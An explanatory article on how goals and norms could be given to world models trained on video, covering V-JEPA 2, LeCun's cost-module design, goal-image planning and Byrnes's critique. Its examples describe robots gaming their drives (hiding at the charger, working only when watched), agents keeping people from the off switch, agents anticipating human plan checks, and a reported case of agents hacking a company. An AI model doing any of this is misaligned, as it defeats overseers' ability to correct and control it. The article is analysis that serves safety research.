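# How human preferences and norms enter AI systems trained mainly by watching video

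## What does a system learn by watching video, and what is missing?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action that a person or a robot might take. Several research groups now train world models mainly on passive video, which the system only watches and which includes no record of the actions taken, the goals pursued or the rewards received. Such video is inexpensive and nearly unlimited, whereas a robot that learns from its own trials gathers data slowly and breaks things. The training produces a predictor but no way to choose between predicted futures, which a system that is to act for people has to get from another source.

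Suppose an owner asks their robot, which has a camera and an arm, to clear the table after dinner. On the table are a lit candle, a half-full wine glass and plates, some with food left on them. One guest is still eating.

The robot's world model turns the camera's pixels into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Given that list and a candidate movement, such as closing the gripper on the rim of a plate and lifting, the model predicts the next latent state. A planner searches for actions whose predicted result scores best, and it may try hundreds of movements inside the model before the arm moves. A policy is a learned rule that maps the camera's view directly to an action, without this search.

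The score comes from the objective, which rates predicted or actual outcomes and so determines what the system tries to bring about. Engineers write an objective either as a cost (also called an energy), a number that the system should make small, or as a reward, a number that it should make large. For example, the cost could be the number of dishes still on the table, or the reward could be the number in the dishwasher. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) lists three capabilities that a world model should support: understanding what a video shows, predicting what comes next, and "planning sequences of actions that achieve a given goal". The goal has to be supplied as an input because the model has no means of producing it.

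The owner's request also covers only part of what people at the table care about. A preference is what a person would rather have happen, and the guest would rather finish the meal. A norm is a shared standard for what anyone may, must or must not do, whatever the task. For example, no one may take a plate from someone who is still eating.

### Predicting pictures and predicting latent states

Some world models generate future frames as images people can view. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, for example, predicts in a compressed space, but a decoder can turn the result into pixels. Other world models predict only the latent state of future frames and don't generate images.

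The argument for predicting latent states rather than the picture itself is that much of any picture is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of leaves on a tree. A generator must place every leaf, while a latent model can represent the path of a moving object and ignore the foliage. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, where "relevant" means relevant to prediction. A hairline crack in a plate or a trace of peanut on a spoon may matter a great deal to a guest but barely affect the next second of video. If the latent states omit such details, a training objective computed on those states can't account for them.

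### Training V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a latent model (the letters stand for Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). Its first training stage uses more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The video comes from four collections: short clips of people handling objects (Something-Something v2), clips of human activities (Kinetics), YouTube tutorials (HowTo100M) and general YouTube footage (YT-Temporal-1B). Training repeats one exercise on clip after clip:

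1. A program cuts the clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides many of them.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible blocks into latent vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors together with markers for the hidden positions and outputs a guess at the latent vectors of the hidden blocks.
4. A slow-moving copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the vectors that the guess ought to match.
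5. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and the predictor so that the gap shrinks.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with its gaps, $y$ the complete clip, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $\Delta$ the position markers and $\bar{E}$ the slow copy. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, which the procedure counts only over the hidden blocks. There is a cheap way to bring this number to zero: an encoder that outputs the same vector for every clip makes prediction trivial. To block it, the researchers set the weights of $\bar{E}$ to a running average of the encoder's past weights and let no training signal flow into it directly.

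At the end of this stage, the model can fill in the missing parts of a video. For example, it can predict that a plate near a moving hand will probably rise. But it does not take actions as input, so it cannot compare what would happen if the robot's gripper closed now with what would happen if it stayed open.

The second stage adds that input, using less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a table-top robot arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. Each four-second clip supplies 16 frames. Seven numbers describe the arm at each frame (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper), and the change in those numbers from one frame to the next is the action. The predictor takes the frames, arm states and actions so far and outputs the latent state of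 the next frame. A further term in the loss trains it to predict two steps ahead from its own output, so that small errors accumulate more slowly. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model that a planner can use.

Neither stage includes information about which outcomes are better or worse. In the first, the loss falls whenever the prediction is accurate, whether a plate lands softly in a sink or shatters on the tiles. In the second, the researchers deliberately ignored any information about rewards, which task the operator was attempting and whether the attempt succeeded, and they trained on failed and successful grasps alike. To make the arm do anything, they then had to give the planner a photograph of the result they wanted.

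Roboticists face the same gap. In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) point out that human video often shows the task, the moment of contact and whether the outcome was a success, but rarely supplies robot actions, forces, task semantics or a reward structure. In their view, the video contains the information in some form, and the hard part is converting it.

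### How much physics?

It is too simple to say that such systems learn physics, or that they don't learn what people want.

Researchers test what a video model has learned about physics with a method from infant psychology called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at a ball that rolls through a wall than at one that bounces off it. With a video model, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The predictor receives the start of a clip and outputs latent states for the rest. The error, which the literature calls "surprise", is the distance between these predicted states and the latent states of the actual rest of the clip. Researchers run a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and count the pair as correct if the impossible one produces the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

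*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found that, by this measure, V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two large multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. With only 128 hours of distinct tutorial video for training, V-JEPA's accuracy stayed above 70% on every property considered in that experiment. V-JEPA did well on whether objects persist and keep their shape, but it did not significantly beat untrained networks on solidity and collisions, both of which matter greatly for a robot working among stacked plates and wine glasses.

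Scores were much lower than 98% on a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses photorealistic scenes built in a game engine, with moving cameras and objects that pass out of view. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% overall and 56.4% on a held-out set, compared with 96.4% and 92.4% for people. Cosmos, which scored 85% on the original IntPhys, fell to 49%. The figures outside the held-out set favour the models, because they come from each model's best run out of several.

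*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether a model's surprise, measured as prediction error, reflects physics. The researchers rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at platform height or keep falling. Physically, it should stop only when the platform is there. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the error tracked the type of motion and identified the impossible event only over the opening. A single error threshold for detecting impossible events wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of a sphere coming to rest on something solid. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to label IntPhys 2 videos as possible or impossible from V-JEPA 2's latent states. Its accuracy was 58%, almost the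 same as Bordes and colleagues got from surprise. The latent states therefore contain some physical information, but not much that is easy to extract.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) examines where in the picture the error arises. In a small V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the score for the whole picture and the score for the spot where the violation occurs gave different answers on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Only the local score was right in 24 pairs, and only the whole-picture score was right in 19, so a whole-picture score can understate or overstate the model's sensitivity to physics. These results come from early in training, however, and by the end the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs.

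Results are better for models that take actions as input. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports consistently higher surprise when an object teleports. Hristov and colleagues tested three such models, including LeWorldModel, and found that feeding any of them a wrong action raised its error. A change of colour alone also raised the error. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that benchmark scores alone cannot fully distinguish sensitivity to physical structure from a general grasp of how videos tend to continue.

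This family of models learns how ordinary scenes usually unfold and, with some robot data, roughly what an arm's movements do, so it is too generous to say that they learn physics. What they learn was enough for V-JEPA 2-AC to pick up cups in two laboratories. It is probably not enough to predict that a stack of plates will tip over when the arm pulls out the third one down.

### How much about people?

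Systems can learn to anticipate human actions by passively watching video. Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking, filmed from the cook's viewpoint in 45 kitchens. Human annotators labelled each action with a verb and a noun, and systems are tested on naming the next action one second before it starts. The score, recall-at-5, is the share of cases in which the right action is among the system's five best guesses, averaged over types of action so that rare ones count as much as common ones. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. With 3,568 possible labels, five random guesses would include the right one about once in 700 tries.

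The guesses are sensible. In one clip the correct answer was "wash sink", and the list also included "turn on water" and "rinse sponge". *JFAA* (2026) and *TAP-JEPA* (2026), two entries to the Epic-Kitchens anticipation challenge, also keep the video model frozen and train only a small classifier on top, but they use the successor model, V-JEPA 2.1.

V-JEPA 2 by itself outputs latent vectors, and a classifier trained on human labels supplies the names of actions. Assran and colleagues also found that most of the accuracy came from the encoder's summary of the present and that the predicted future added only a little. They conclude that the task mostly requires understanding what is going on rather than forecasting. Accuracy drops sharply as the gap between the video and the predicted action grows from one second to ten. Still, the latent states must hold some information about what cooks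 do, because a small classifier can recover a cook's next move from them.

Learning to predict what people will do, however, doesn't give a system the goal of helping them do it. Suppose a guest stands up with an armful of plates and the system's top prediction is "put plate in sink". The system ranks actions only by how likely they are, so nothing in it favors plates in the sink over plates on the floor. If the guest is unsteady and the top prediction is "drop plate", training counts that prediction as a success when the plates fall. A robot could use the same prediction to help the guest or to get in the way.

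A robot may predict that a guest is about to put the plates in the sink, but for it to help her, someone has to add an objective that treats plates in the sink as a good outcome and keeping her path clear as a way to achieve it. Good outcomes are not straightforward to infer from predicted behaviour, because people act from habit and by mistake as well as on purpose, and a good predictor reproduces all of it. The most useful action for the robot may also be one the guest would never take, such as steadying the stack from the other side.

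One shortcut is to have the robot do whatever the model predicts a person would do in its place. This is imitation, and it makes the footage the standard for the robot's behavior, so how well it works depends on what people film.

### What people film, and what researchers keep

People choose what to record and which recordings to upload. A tutorial shows someone who wants to look competent completing a task, usually with the mistakes edited out. Hardly anyone posts twenty minutes of ordinary tidying, but somebody will post a waiter dropping thirty glasses. Online video therefore probably over-represents both neat success and spectacular failure, and how often something appears is a poor guide to how much people want it. Norms are even harder to learn from video, because things nobody does leave no footage, and an act that is missing because it is forbidden looks the same in the data as one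 that is missing because it is too dull to film.

The choice of footage affects even what a model learns about physics. Garrido and colleagues trained the same model separately on three video collections. It scored best on intuitive-physics tests when trained on tutorials, and almost at chance when trained on clips of isolated hand movements.

Researchers then make their own selection. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues cut the general YouTube footage into 316 million scenes, grouped similar scenes into 1.5 million clusters, and kept only the roughly 210,000 clusters that matched at least one video from four reference datasets of human activity. They gave some extra weight to one of the four, the training portion of Epic-Kitchens. They kept the test videos out of the pool, so the model didn't score 39.7 by memorising answers, but it was already familiar with kitchens. They also set by hand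 how often training draws on each source, and tutorials supply nearly a third of the draws. Even the robot recordings reflect human purposes, because a person steered the arm with a task in mind. So "unlabelled" video already reflects uploaders' preferences about what is worth showing and researchers' preferences about which abilities to build. These preferences affect how often each kind of scene appears in training, but the scenes are not scored as better or worse.

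### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

Once somebody does add an objective, it can come apart from what people meant in two ways that call for different repairs.

An objective is misspecified when it scores some outcomes differently from how the people concerned would. Suppose a robot is scored on how few objects its camera can see on a table. Sweeping everything onto the floor earns a perfect score, and so does clearing the table while a guest is still eating. In both cases the robot does what the objective rewards, so the fix is to change the objective.

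Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with a correct signal competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. For example, a robot might learn a policy for clearing tables from rewards that people assign correctly, but only in practice runs where the diners have already left. "Remove all the plates" and "remove the plates that people have finished with" would then earn identical rewards, and the policy may learn the first. If it does, the robot will take a half-eaten meal from a guest who lingers. The people who gave the rewards would have marked this down, but the finished policy runs without them. Rewriting the reward would not help, because it was already correct. The robot needed practice runs in which someone was still eating. A planner that computes a hand-written objective at each step is less prone to this failure, but if the objective is itself a learned model,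 that model can confuse the two goals in the same way.

### Where preferences can enter

- **The footage:** what people film and upload, and what researchers keep.
- **A built-in cost:** a function that engineers write by hand and fix in place.
- **A goal picture:** a photograph of the cleared table, for the planner to match.
- **Recorded behaviour:** inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain what people on video do, and simpler methods treat the later frames of a task as better than the earlier ones.
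- **Language:** an instruction such as "clear the table, but leave the candle".
- **A visual reward model:** a learned model that scores images or video of the robot's behaviour, usually against an instruction.
- **Limits:** rules, written or learned, on what the robot may do whatever its goal, which is where most norms would have to go.
- **Direct feedback:** people's labels, comparisons and corrections of what the system does.

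## What would a built-in cost module do, and would it make the system safe?

The most direct way to supply an objective is for engineers to write one and hard-wire it into the system. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described how this might work in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that introduced the JEPA family of world models, to which V-JEPA 2 belongs. The paper sketches a complete agent in which the world model is one part and a cost module determines what the agent tries to achieve.

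### The parts and how they plan

In a robot that clears the table, a perception module would estimate the current state of the scene from the camera, and the world model would predict the states that follow from a series of movements. The cost module would turn each state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. An actor module, which contains a planner and policies, would propose the movements. A memory would store states together with their costs. A configurator would set up the other modules for each task, so when the owner asks for a clear table, it has to make dishes on the table count as a cost.

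The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which covers immediate conditions such as an overheated gripper and must then stay fixed. The critic is a neural network that predicts future intrinsic cost. The robot needs a critic because the planner looks only a short way ahead. A robot that sets off with a full tray and an almost empty battery incurs little intrinsic cost in the next five seconds but a lot two minutes later. A trained critic would output a high number as soon as the robot set off.

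The critic learns from the robot's own history. Each entry in the memory holds a time $\tau$, the state $s_\tau$ and its intrinsic cost $IC(s_\tau)$. Training picks a past state, looks up the intrinsic cost a little later, at $\tau+\delta$, and adjusts the critic $TC$ to shrink

$$\left\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \right\|^2$$

The memory may also hold states that the world model only imagined during planning, so a critic can inherit the world model's mistakes.

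Both parts are sums of smaller terms. The total cost of a state is

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

where each $IC_i$ is one built-in drive, each $TC_j$ is one learned prediction, and the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ come from the configurator. Planning is then a search for the actions that minimise the summed cost of the states that the world model, written $\mathrm{Pred}$, predicts:

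$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \qquad \text{where} \quad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

The robot carries out the first action or two of the best sequence, looks again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, neural networks learn the world model and part of the cost. Every module is also differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in each movement would change the total cost, and can improve the plan step by step instead of trying movements at random.

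### What the fixed part would contain

LeCun gives examples of drives rather than a specification. Equivalents of pain, hunger and fear would help keep the robot working by registering excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. A curiosity drive would reward new situations, so that the world model trains on varied experience. Social drives would reward the robot for being with people, receiving their praise and perceiving their joy, and penalise it for perceiving their pain. The module would also penalise holding a dangerous tool. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from the same year, adds a penalty for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints.

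The paper gives no formula for any of these drives and no weights. They differ greatly in how hard they are to measure, and each has a cheap solution that nobody intended:

| Drive | What the robot would have to measure | An unwanted way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Battery charge | Never leave the charger |
| Pain | Force and temperature at the arm | Leave the hot dishes on the table |
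| Curiosity | How new a situation is | Stack the wine glasses in untried ways |
| Human company | Whether people are present | Clear slowly, so that guests stay |
| Praise | Whether speech is praise, and for whom | Work only while someone is watching |
| Human joy | Feelings, judged from faces and voices | Keep people smiling at the camera |

An ordinary sensor can measure the battery charge, and a detector trained on labelled pictures can find people. No sensor measures joy, so somebody would have to train a model to judge it, and the choice of examples would define what the robot treats as joy.

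The design also determines whose preferences count. Engineers choose the drives before the robot is sold. The owner's request reaches the cost through the configurator, which LeCun calls "the most mysterious" module. He leaves open how it would break a task into subgoals. The guest who is still eating has made no request, so they affect the cost only by looking pleased or upset. The norm against taking that guest's plate is absent unless an engineer wrote it in.

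The drives are fixed but their weights are not, and setting a drive's weight to zero disables it as effectively as deleting it. LeCun recognizes part of this problem. He suggests that the configurator should only reweight the intrinsic terms, because more complex adjustments might make the drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He mentions these guardrails only in passing and does not specify what they would be.

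### Task objectives and guardrails

Two years later guardrails had their own place in the design. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun divides the objective into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed and exist to ensure safety. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs apply to every state on the way there. As a formula, the planner minimises

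$$\mathrm{Task}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Guard}(s_t)$$

This suits norms better than scoring only the result, because many norms concern how someone gets a result. The table looks the same at the end whether the arm reached across a guest's face or came in from the side.

In August 2025, LeCun gave examples of guardrails in reply to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should have something like a parent's nurturing instinct. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, they included subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he wants to build AI that can act only in pursuit of the goals people set for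 it, and only within guardrails.

An engineer could probably write the knife rule today, using one detector for people, another for knives and a reading of the arm's speed. A rule for subservience is much harder to write. If the owner wants the table cleared and the guest wants to finish eating, requiring the robot to be subservient doesn't settle which of them it should obey.

A guardrail in this form only adds to a plan's total cost, so the planner will override it when the task lowers the cost by more. Suppose each dish left on the table adds 1, and the guardrail adds 3 for a reach close to a person. If one such reach collects four dishes, it removes 4 and adds 3, so the planner chooses it. Engineers could instead add 100 for touching someone. But if the planner averages over uncertain futures, a 2% chance of contact adds only 2, and four dishes still outweigh it. LeCun's slides also allow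 planning for the worst case. That would prevent the trade, but the robot might then stay still whenever anyone sits at the table, because a collision is nearly always possible.

### The case for an explicit objective

The slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Companies make chatbots polite by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further, on examples or ratings, until it behaves acceptably. LeCun argues that chatbots remain uncontrollable even after fine-tuning. If each word has a chance $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ words is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never repaired later. A planner also accumulates errors when it feeds its world model's predictions back into the model, so the argument favours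 planners less clearly than LeCun suggests.

A better reason to like the design is that its objective is a separate part with a known location. Engineers can read the list of drives, argue about it, and test each term on recorded scenes before any robot arm moves. A policy trained end to end on rewards contains no such list.

The cost also applies when the robot acts, since the planner scores each plan before the robot carries it out. This gives some protection against goal misgeneralization. Engineers can add a guardrail without retraining the world model. LeCun adds that a robot with an objective copes with surprises better than one following a programmed routine, since it can look for another way to reach the same end.

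LeCun's own paper describes an exception to this checking. Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so after enough practice the agent trains a policy to copy the planner's choices and then acts from the policy alone. In this reactive mode, the agent chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A robot that had practised in empty dining rooms could repeat the habit at a table where someone is still eating, with no guardrail to check the policy's actions. The claim of safety by design would cover such habits only if something checked them too.

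### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun has since left Meta to build this kind of system. His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" AI for uses that include robotics, healthcare and industrial control. It says there that the AI plans its actions "subject to safety guardrails", but does not say what the guardrails are.

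The company's papers so far concern prediction and planning. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, whose authors include LeCun, stack several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predicted states become subgoals for the level below. On a simulated maze task, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The top-level planner minimises

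$$\left\| \hat{z}_{H} - g \right\|^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the last predicted latent state and $g$ is the latent state of the goal. The lower levels minimise the distance to their subgoals. None of these objectives includes a drive, a critic or a guardrail, and the four simulated environments contain no people for a social drive to respond to. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies how robot world models improve with scale, also plans by distance to a goal image. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), an overview of the company's output up to 12 October, describes further papers on control theory, finance and driving, but none on guardrails.

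No system published in 2025 or 2026 seems to implement a cost module with LeCun's social terms. The closest is probably *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a November paper on manoeuvring vehicles, including one with a trailer. Its task cost has terms for position, heading and control. A separate shield widens the predicted path to allow for uncertainty and checks it against constraints. The shield addresses the kind of physical safety that LeCun's low-level rules describe, but nothing in the system corresponds to empathy or subservience.

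LeCun was still confident in October 2026. He told Forlini, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about recent incidents in which AI agents went astray, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blamed leaky containment and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." A planner with a built-in cost would also do exactly what it was asked to do, so its safety depends on the objective that cost defines.

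### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, whose full-time research is on how to write such a cost, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost module.

Byrnes begins with the drives for hunger, pain and curiosity. If low battery is a cost, plans score better when nobody can keep the robot from its charger. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and controlling resources. Deleting the three drives would not remove the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a system whose task is to design a better solar cell also does worse if someone turns it off. Byrnes anticipates the reply that people get hungry and curious too, and still make good colleagues.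 He answers that people also have built-in motives for kindness, which nobody knows how to program.

This reasoning holds for a planner that can foresee human interference and has some means of preventing it. An arm that plans one grasp at a time has neither. However, the critic makes the short planning horizon less reassuring, because it estimates costs that lie beyond that horizon. If people have often unplugged the robot, its critic may assign a high cost to any state with a person near the socket. The planner will then favour movements that keep people away, even though it has no long-term plan to do so.

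LeCun doesn't say how to build the social drives, so Byrnes reconstructs a method. People look at frames from the robot's camera and give 1-to-10 answers to five questions, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the answers, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

In one of his examples, the machine straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it repeatedly. Every question gets an ideal answer, so the objective was misspecified from the start. In another, the machine edits films of happy people and finds that adding certain odd textures raises the score above that of any real scene. The questions may have been fine in this case, but the network is scoring images unlike any that people labelled.

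One commenter on the post objected that the cost module would take latent states as input, not raw pixels. That is correct, since in LeCun's paper the module's input comes from perception or from the world model. Byrnes conceded that this might make the learned score generalize better, but he expected labelling to become harder because annotators would have to judge lists of numbers they can't read. The latent states may also change as the world model keeps learning, while the function that scores them stays fixed. Another suggestion was to train more networks to translate latent states into text, though any translation errors would then enter the labels.

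In another reply, Peter McCluskey proposed training a model on footage of realistic body language and asking it how a person would feel. Byrnes answered that a video predictor can only predict what the next frame might be. Another commenter pointed out that a small classifier, trained on a modest number of labelled clips, could identify feelings from the predictor's latent states. Byrnes agreed, and noted that this was the supervised step he had already described, with a better starting point. The results for V-JEPA 2 fit his answer, since naming a cook's next action also required a classifier trained on human labels. Training on passive video can reduce the number of labels needed to score joy, but people still have to decide what counts as joy and whether joy is the right thing to score.

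Some commenters wanted a better target, and one proposed predicting how people today would judge an outcome if they were informed and not manipulated. That would rule out the heroin, because people today object to it. Byrnes accepts that edits like this improve on LeCun's sketch. The prediction would still come from a learned model, so it would have to stay accurate in situations that nobody has labelled. This part of the objection still applies to joy, praise and empathy, but hardly to battery charge or force, which sensors measure directly.

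The critic has to generalize as well, even if the intrinsic cost is perfect. A critic trained on months of cold plates has no basis for predicting a high cost when the arm carries boiling soup over a child. This would be goal misgeneralization inside a learned part of the objective. Unlike the frozen score, the critic keeps learning from the costs that follow, so it can correct its predictions after the robot makes a mistake, which may be acceptable when the robot breaks a plate but not when it burns someone.

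The planner makes both kinds of error more dangerous because it selects actions with low cost scores, even when those scores are wrong. In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which tries to speed up H-JEPA's planning, the standard planner starts at each level with between 25 and 800 candidate action sequences and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds by following the slope of the cost. Researchers use much the same technique to construct adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. The planner has less freedom because it controls movements, not pixels. But the slope also depends on the world model's predictions, so the search can settle on movements that the model wrongly predicts will have good results.

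Byrnes considers one repair, a penalty on unfamiliar situations. He sees some promise in it but expects the obvious versions to severely limit the system's ability to learn and invent. That loss would be serious for scientific research. A household robot could tolerate it because it doesn't need to invent new ways to clear a table. However, the penalty would work directly against the curiosity drive on LeCun's list.

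Fixing the intrinsic cost protects it from drift, but also preserves any mistakes in it. One commenter suggested treating "immutable" as a matter of degree and letting people revise the cost slowly, under supervision, between versions. This partly answers the objection, as long as people notice the mistake and the system hasn't gained both a reason and the means to stop them from correcting it. Another commenter warned that an agent can leave the module intact but change what reaches it, by avoiding certain information or altering its own memories.

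Byrnes supports his main conclusion well: there is no strong reason to expect a system built on LeCun's sketch to be controllable or kind. In the comments he goes further and says that LeCun's version would almost certainly produce AIs that want to kill people. This claim is harder to establish because it assumes systems far more capable than current robots, and because LeCun's proposal specifies so little that it gives weak grounds for confidently predicting either safety or disaster.

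### Can people check the plan first?

Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) is more hopeful. If people can learn to read the world model's latent states, they can see what the agent is about to do and block any plan that contains a catastrophic state. This would catch some errors in the cost, whatever their source. A commenter objected that the latent states were just another pile of vectors. Vendrov replied that a planner at least provides a causal explanation for each action: it predicted that the action would lead to a particular low-cost state. Byrnes commented that reading such a model looks extraordinarily hard, perhaps impossible, and would be even harder in other designs. Both therefore consider this architecture easier to interpret than its rivals, but they disagree about how much that advantage matters.

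Vendrov's hope could fail if a powerful agent learned to anticipate the checks. Developers would also be tempted to skip checks because of their cost, which he guesses would rise about tenfold with each further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%. And if engineers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator may become biased towards certain actions independently, so the plan would no longer explain the system's behaviour. In H-JEPA, planning stays separate because training adjusts only the networks that encode and predict, and the planner searches for actions afterwards.

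H-JEPA also gives an early indication of what a human checker would see. Zhang and colleagues trained decoders, for illustration only, that turn the latent states at each level back into pictures. In one test environment, the agent shares four rooms with a distractor dot that moves independently and sometimes jumps at random. The agent stays visible at every level, but the distractor fades at the higher ones because its position is hard to predict far ahead. People also move independently and are hard to predict, so if a household robot's model treated them the same way, someone checking its long-range plan would see where the robot was going but not who was in its path. A guardrail cost computed at that level would also fail to account for those people, and the design in LeCun's slides relies on guardrails at every level.

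## What happens when the goal is a picture?

The latent-state planners that researchers have put on real robots use a much simpler objective than LeCun's cost module. A person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, and the planner searches for movements whose predicted outcome resembles it. Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC to move a robot arm this way, and most later planners in the family do the same.

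### The distance to a goal image

The encoder turns both the current camera frame and the goal photograph into latent states. In V-JEPA 2-AC, each is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each position, or about 360,000 numbers in all. The world model predicts the grid that would follow from a sequence of actions, and the cost is the distance between that prediction and the goal's grid:

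$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \left\| P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the latent state of the current frame, $s_k$ the position of the arm and gripper, $\hat{a}_{1:T}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $P$ the latent state that the model predicts after those actions, and $z_g$ the latent state of the photograph. The double bars again stand for the sum of absolute differences.

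The planner measures how bad an outcome is with the same latent distance that the training loss uses to measure prediction error, although nobody trained the latent states to judge outcomes. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that such a planner ranks its candidates by this distance alone.

### Searching for actions

V-JEPA 2-AC looks for the lowest cost with the cross-entropy method, which needs only the cost of each candidate and not its slope:

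1. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences. Each number in each action comes from a bell curve, which starts with a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and the planner computes the distance from there to the goal.
3. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest cost. The planner released with LeWorldModel, for example, keeps 30 out of 300.
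4. It refits the bell curves to the sequences it kept, so that the next batch clusters around them.
5. After several rounds, it takes the mean of the final curves as its plan.
6. As in other model-predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action before the planner starts again.

In a timed comparison, Assran and colleagues used 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of one action, which took 16 seconds per movement on a single graphics card. They capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in the training data. With a horizon of one, the planner chooses the small movement that makes the scene look most like the photograph straight away.

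This can work even if the cost function is inexact. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about half the correct length, and the arm can cover the remaining distance on the next step.

### Tests in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the Droid recordings. They collected no training data there and gave the planner images from one uncalibrated, low-resolution camera. The main baseline was Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained to imitate more than a million robot trajectories. Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid to accept goal images.

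| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Each figure is an average of ten trials in each laboratory, so small differences mean little. Results with the cup, for instance, were better in pick-and-place than in grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp.

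In the second laboratory, the researchers also planned with Nvidia's Cosmos, which they had trained further on Droid. With Cosmos, the robot succeeded in 80% of reaching trials and 20% of box grasps, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. Planning each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates.

For pick-and-place, the planner received three goal photographs. It spent four steps working toward the first, which showed the object in the gripper, ten toward the second, which showed the object near its destination, and four toward the last. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages and decided how long each should last.

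*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, given only the final photograph and no sub-goals, failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The arm has to make movements that temporarily make the scene look less like the photograph, and a planner that chooses movements for immediate resemblance avoids them. Adding a longer-range world model to supply sub-goals, as H-JEPA does, raised success to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box.

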